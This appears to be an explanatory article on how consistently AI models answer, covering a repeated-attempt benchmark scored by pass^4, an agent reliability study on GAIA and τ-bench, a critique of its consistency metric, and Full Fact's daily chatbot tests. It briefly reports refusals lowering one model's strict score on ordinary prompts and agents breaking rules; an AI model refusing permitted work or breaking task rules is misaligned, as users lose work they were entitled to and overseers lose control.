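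The team kept the first prompt of each family only if at least one of five current models failed it at least once in four attempts. The prompt also had to be simple to explain, solvable by common sense and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of seven models had to fail each variant. Four people then tried each first prompt without a calculator or other aids, and the team dropped the family if fewer than three solved it. A further audit removed 115 of the remaining 251 families for faults such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer in the key.

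People make mistakes even on these easy tasks. On the first prompts that survived, people were right 90.8% of the time, and all four succeeded on 86 of the 136. Nobody measured how often one person would solve a whole family repeatedly, so there is no human score to compare with the models' strictest score.

Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times. The team then calculated pass^4, the chance that four of the six attempts, chosen at random, would all be right. A model that fails once in six attempts scores 33% on that prompt, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the failure.

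The strictest measure, family pass^4, requires all 16 answers to be right, four on each of the four prompts, while family pass@4 requires only one. Every model scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4, but scores on family pass^4 ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The gap between the two scores was smallest for GPT-6.2 Astra (7.6 points) and largest for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (80.1 points).

This difference reflects both inconsistency and inability. A model that always solved one prompt in a family and never the other three would score 100% on the lenient measure and zero on the strict one, even though its results never varied from run to run. Kelly and colleagues conclude that a lack of underlying capability is rarely why leading models fail these tasks. But they also find that, on average, prompts that a model failed in all six runs account for about half the shortfall on the strict measure.

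### Failures cluster on single prompts

If all failures were independent, a model's strict score would be its single-attempt accuracy raised to the 16th power. The table compares this prediction with the actual score. The fourth column shows the predicted score under a weaker assumption, that failures can cluster on a prompt but are independent between the four prompts in a family. This prediction is the model's pass^4 on single prompts raised to the fourth power.

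| Model | Right on one attempt | All 16 right, if every attempt were independent | All 16 right, if only the prompts were independent | All 16 right, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |
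| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 1% | 14% | 25.6% |

Failures cluster strongly, mostly within single prompts. For Gemini 4 Carbon, allowing for this clustering raises the predicted score from 49% to 77%, and clustering within families accounts for only three of those 28 points. Attempts at the same prompt tend to fail together because some prompts are harder for the model than others. The attempts don't influence each other, since the model starts afresh each time.

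The published scores also imply that after failing a prompt once, 17 of the models have a 52% to 71% chance of failing it on all three further attempts, compared with about 95% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 on single prompts are almost equal, at 97.9% and 97.5%. Most of its 7.6-point family gap therefore comes from roughly 11 prompts that it nearly always gets wrong, and very little comes from answers that change between runs.

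More reasoning made Astra more consistent on prompts it could already solve, but didn't help it solve more of them. At its low reasoning setting, its pass@4 was the same 97.9%, but its pass^4 was only 90.7%. Gemini 4 Neon showed no such gain, as its pass^4 was about 96% at both settings.

Repeating the test hardly changes the order of the models, but it does change the gaps between them. Across all 18 models, single-attempt accuracy and the strict score, which requires success on all 16 attempts, have a rank correlation of more than 0.99. Claude Opus 5.5 trails Astra by 6.6 points on single-attempt accuracy and by 29.4 on the strict score. If failures were independent across attempts, the strict-score gap would have been about 47 points. Refusals lowered Opus 5.5's strict score by 4.4 points.

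The results don't estimate how reliable models are on everyday questions, because the team kept only prompts that a model available at the time had failed. Of the 18 models tested, 16 came out after the team chose the prompts, so most didn't face questions selected for their own mistakes. But models often share weaknesses. In one family of four prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. On that variant, 78 of 108 attempts were wrong, compared with 11 wrong attempts on the other three prompts combined.

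The benchmark is also weak evidence about hallucination, since 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Another 8% were closer to hallucination, because the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question that the prompt had altered. These shares are approximate because Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, classified the errors, using only one failed answer per model and prompt. Gemini 4 Carbon classified them separately and assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

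### Reliability in agents

Agents have more ways to be inconsistent because their tasks take several steps. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and running code. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent tried every task five times under normal conditions. Further runs tested how it handled faults and reworded instructions.

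| Dimension | The twelve metrics | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, kinds of action, order of actions, resources used | Outcomes often differ between runs, and agents repeat kinds of action more than their order |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Most models score near the maximum on the first two but differ widely on the third |
| Predictability | Calibration, AUROC, Brier score | Calibration has improved in recent models, but AUROC has not clearly improved on GAIA |
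| Safety | Rule-breaking, severity of harm | The newest models break fewer rules |

Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions into an overall reliability score, leaving out safety because a good average can hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers conclude that greater capability may not be enough to make agents reliable.

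The finding that reliability rises more slowly than accuracy depends partly on how the reliability score combines its parts. Resistance to tool faults and resistance to changed formats together make up two ninths of the score, and most models were already near the maximum on both, so that part of the score could rise very little.

Predictability, another part of the reliability score, tends to rise with accuracy because it is measured as one minus the Brier score, which rewards accuracy as well as calibration. This should have helped overall reliability keep up with accuracy, which makes the near-flat result on GAIA more striking.

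On GAIA, models became better at estimating their overall success rate but not at predicting which tasks they would fail. Rewording instructions lowered several models' accuracy on GAIA, perhaps because a small misunderstanding can lead an agent to run a different web search, which affects every later step.

### Is outcome consistency independent of capability?

Rabanser and colleagues describe all four dimensions as independent of raw capability. Their formula for outcome consistency, the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, can be used to test that claim. The next table compares the formula with pass^4 for a single task.

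| True success rate, p | (2p − 1)² | Average score when measured with five runs | Pass^4, if attempts are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 66% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Rabanser and colleagues deliberately give a perfect consistency score to an agent that always fails. They argue that an agent that fails the same tasks every time is easier to fix and to guard against than one that fails different tasks from run to run.

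The third column shows that using only five runs makes unstable agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds half the time has a true consistency score of zero. But it will rarely succeed in exactly half of its attempts, and can't when there are five, so its measured score averages 0.20.

Accuracy still limits how low outcome consistency can be. An agent with average accuracy A must score at least (2A − 1)², the score it would get if its success rate were the same on every task. At 50% accuracy, the score can be anything from 0 to 1. At 90% it must be at least 0.64, and at 99% at least 0.96. Accuracy therefore constrains the score least near 50% and leaves it little room to vary near 100%.

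Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. This is a good reason to keep measuring consistency, but the metric still depends on capability, because accuracy limits how much consistency can vary even when accuracy is well below 100%.

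When accuracy is below 50%, raising it can lower outcome consistency. Suppose a new model raises the success rate on every task from 10% to 50%. Outcome consistency would fall from 0.64 to zero, even though users would get five times as many successes. Another 40-point gain in accuracy, to 90%, would bring consistency back to 0.64.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. But a small model can also be consistent by failing every time. The researchers think something similar explains why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks.

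One way to separate consistency from accuracy is to measure how far a consistency score lies between the minimum possible at the agent's accuracy and 1. At 60% accuracy the minimum is 0.04, so a score of 0.52 is halfway to 1. At 90% accuracy the minimum is 0.64, so a score of 0.82 is also halfway. Two agents with these scores have failures that are equally concentrated on particular tasks, even though the second agent's raw consistency is much higher.

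The same limit helps reconcile the two studies. On Humanity's First Exam, single-attempt accuracy ranged from 69% to 98%. The minimum possible outcome consistency is 0.14 at 69% accuracy and 0.91 at 98%, so the most accurate models had to be fairly consistent. Agents closer to 50% accuracy can vary much more between runs, so their consistency need not rise with accuracy.

### The same question on different days

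A chatbot's answers can also change over weeks, as companies update their models and as the web pages the chatbot searches change. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and published the results in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The test covered five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. Fact-checkers marked repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support.

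They marked the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions. Consistency meant giving materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Other weaknesses included presenting outdated information as current and treating rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and a chatbot could make either mistake consistently.

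Asking a chatbot the same question every day can expose errors that a single test would probably miss. A chatbot with a 97% chance of answering correctly each day, independently of other days, would have an 88% chance of being wrong at least once in 70 days. But Full Fact's summary doesn't give the share of answers that changed, so its results can't be converted into pass^k or compared with the laboratory figures.

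Some changes between days are also improvements. In an earlier trial, Full Fact found 39 major errors in five months of asking chatbots about false claims circulating online. For example, an AI-generated image of a Ryanair cabin window was described as real by most of the models asked about it. Some chatbots corrected their errors days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept repeating them. Asking each question several times a day would help separate random variation, which appears within a day, from corrections that last.
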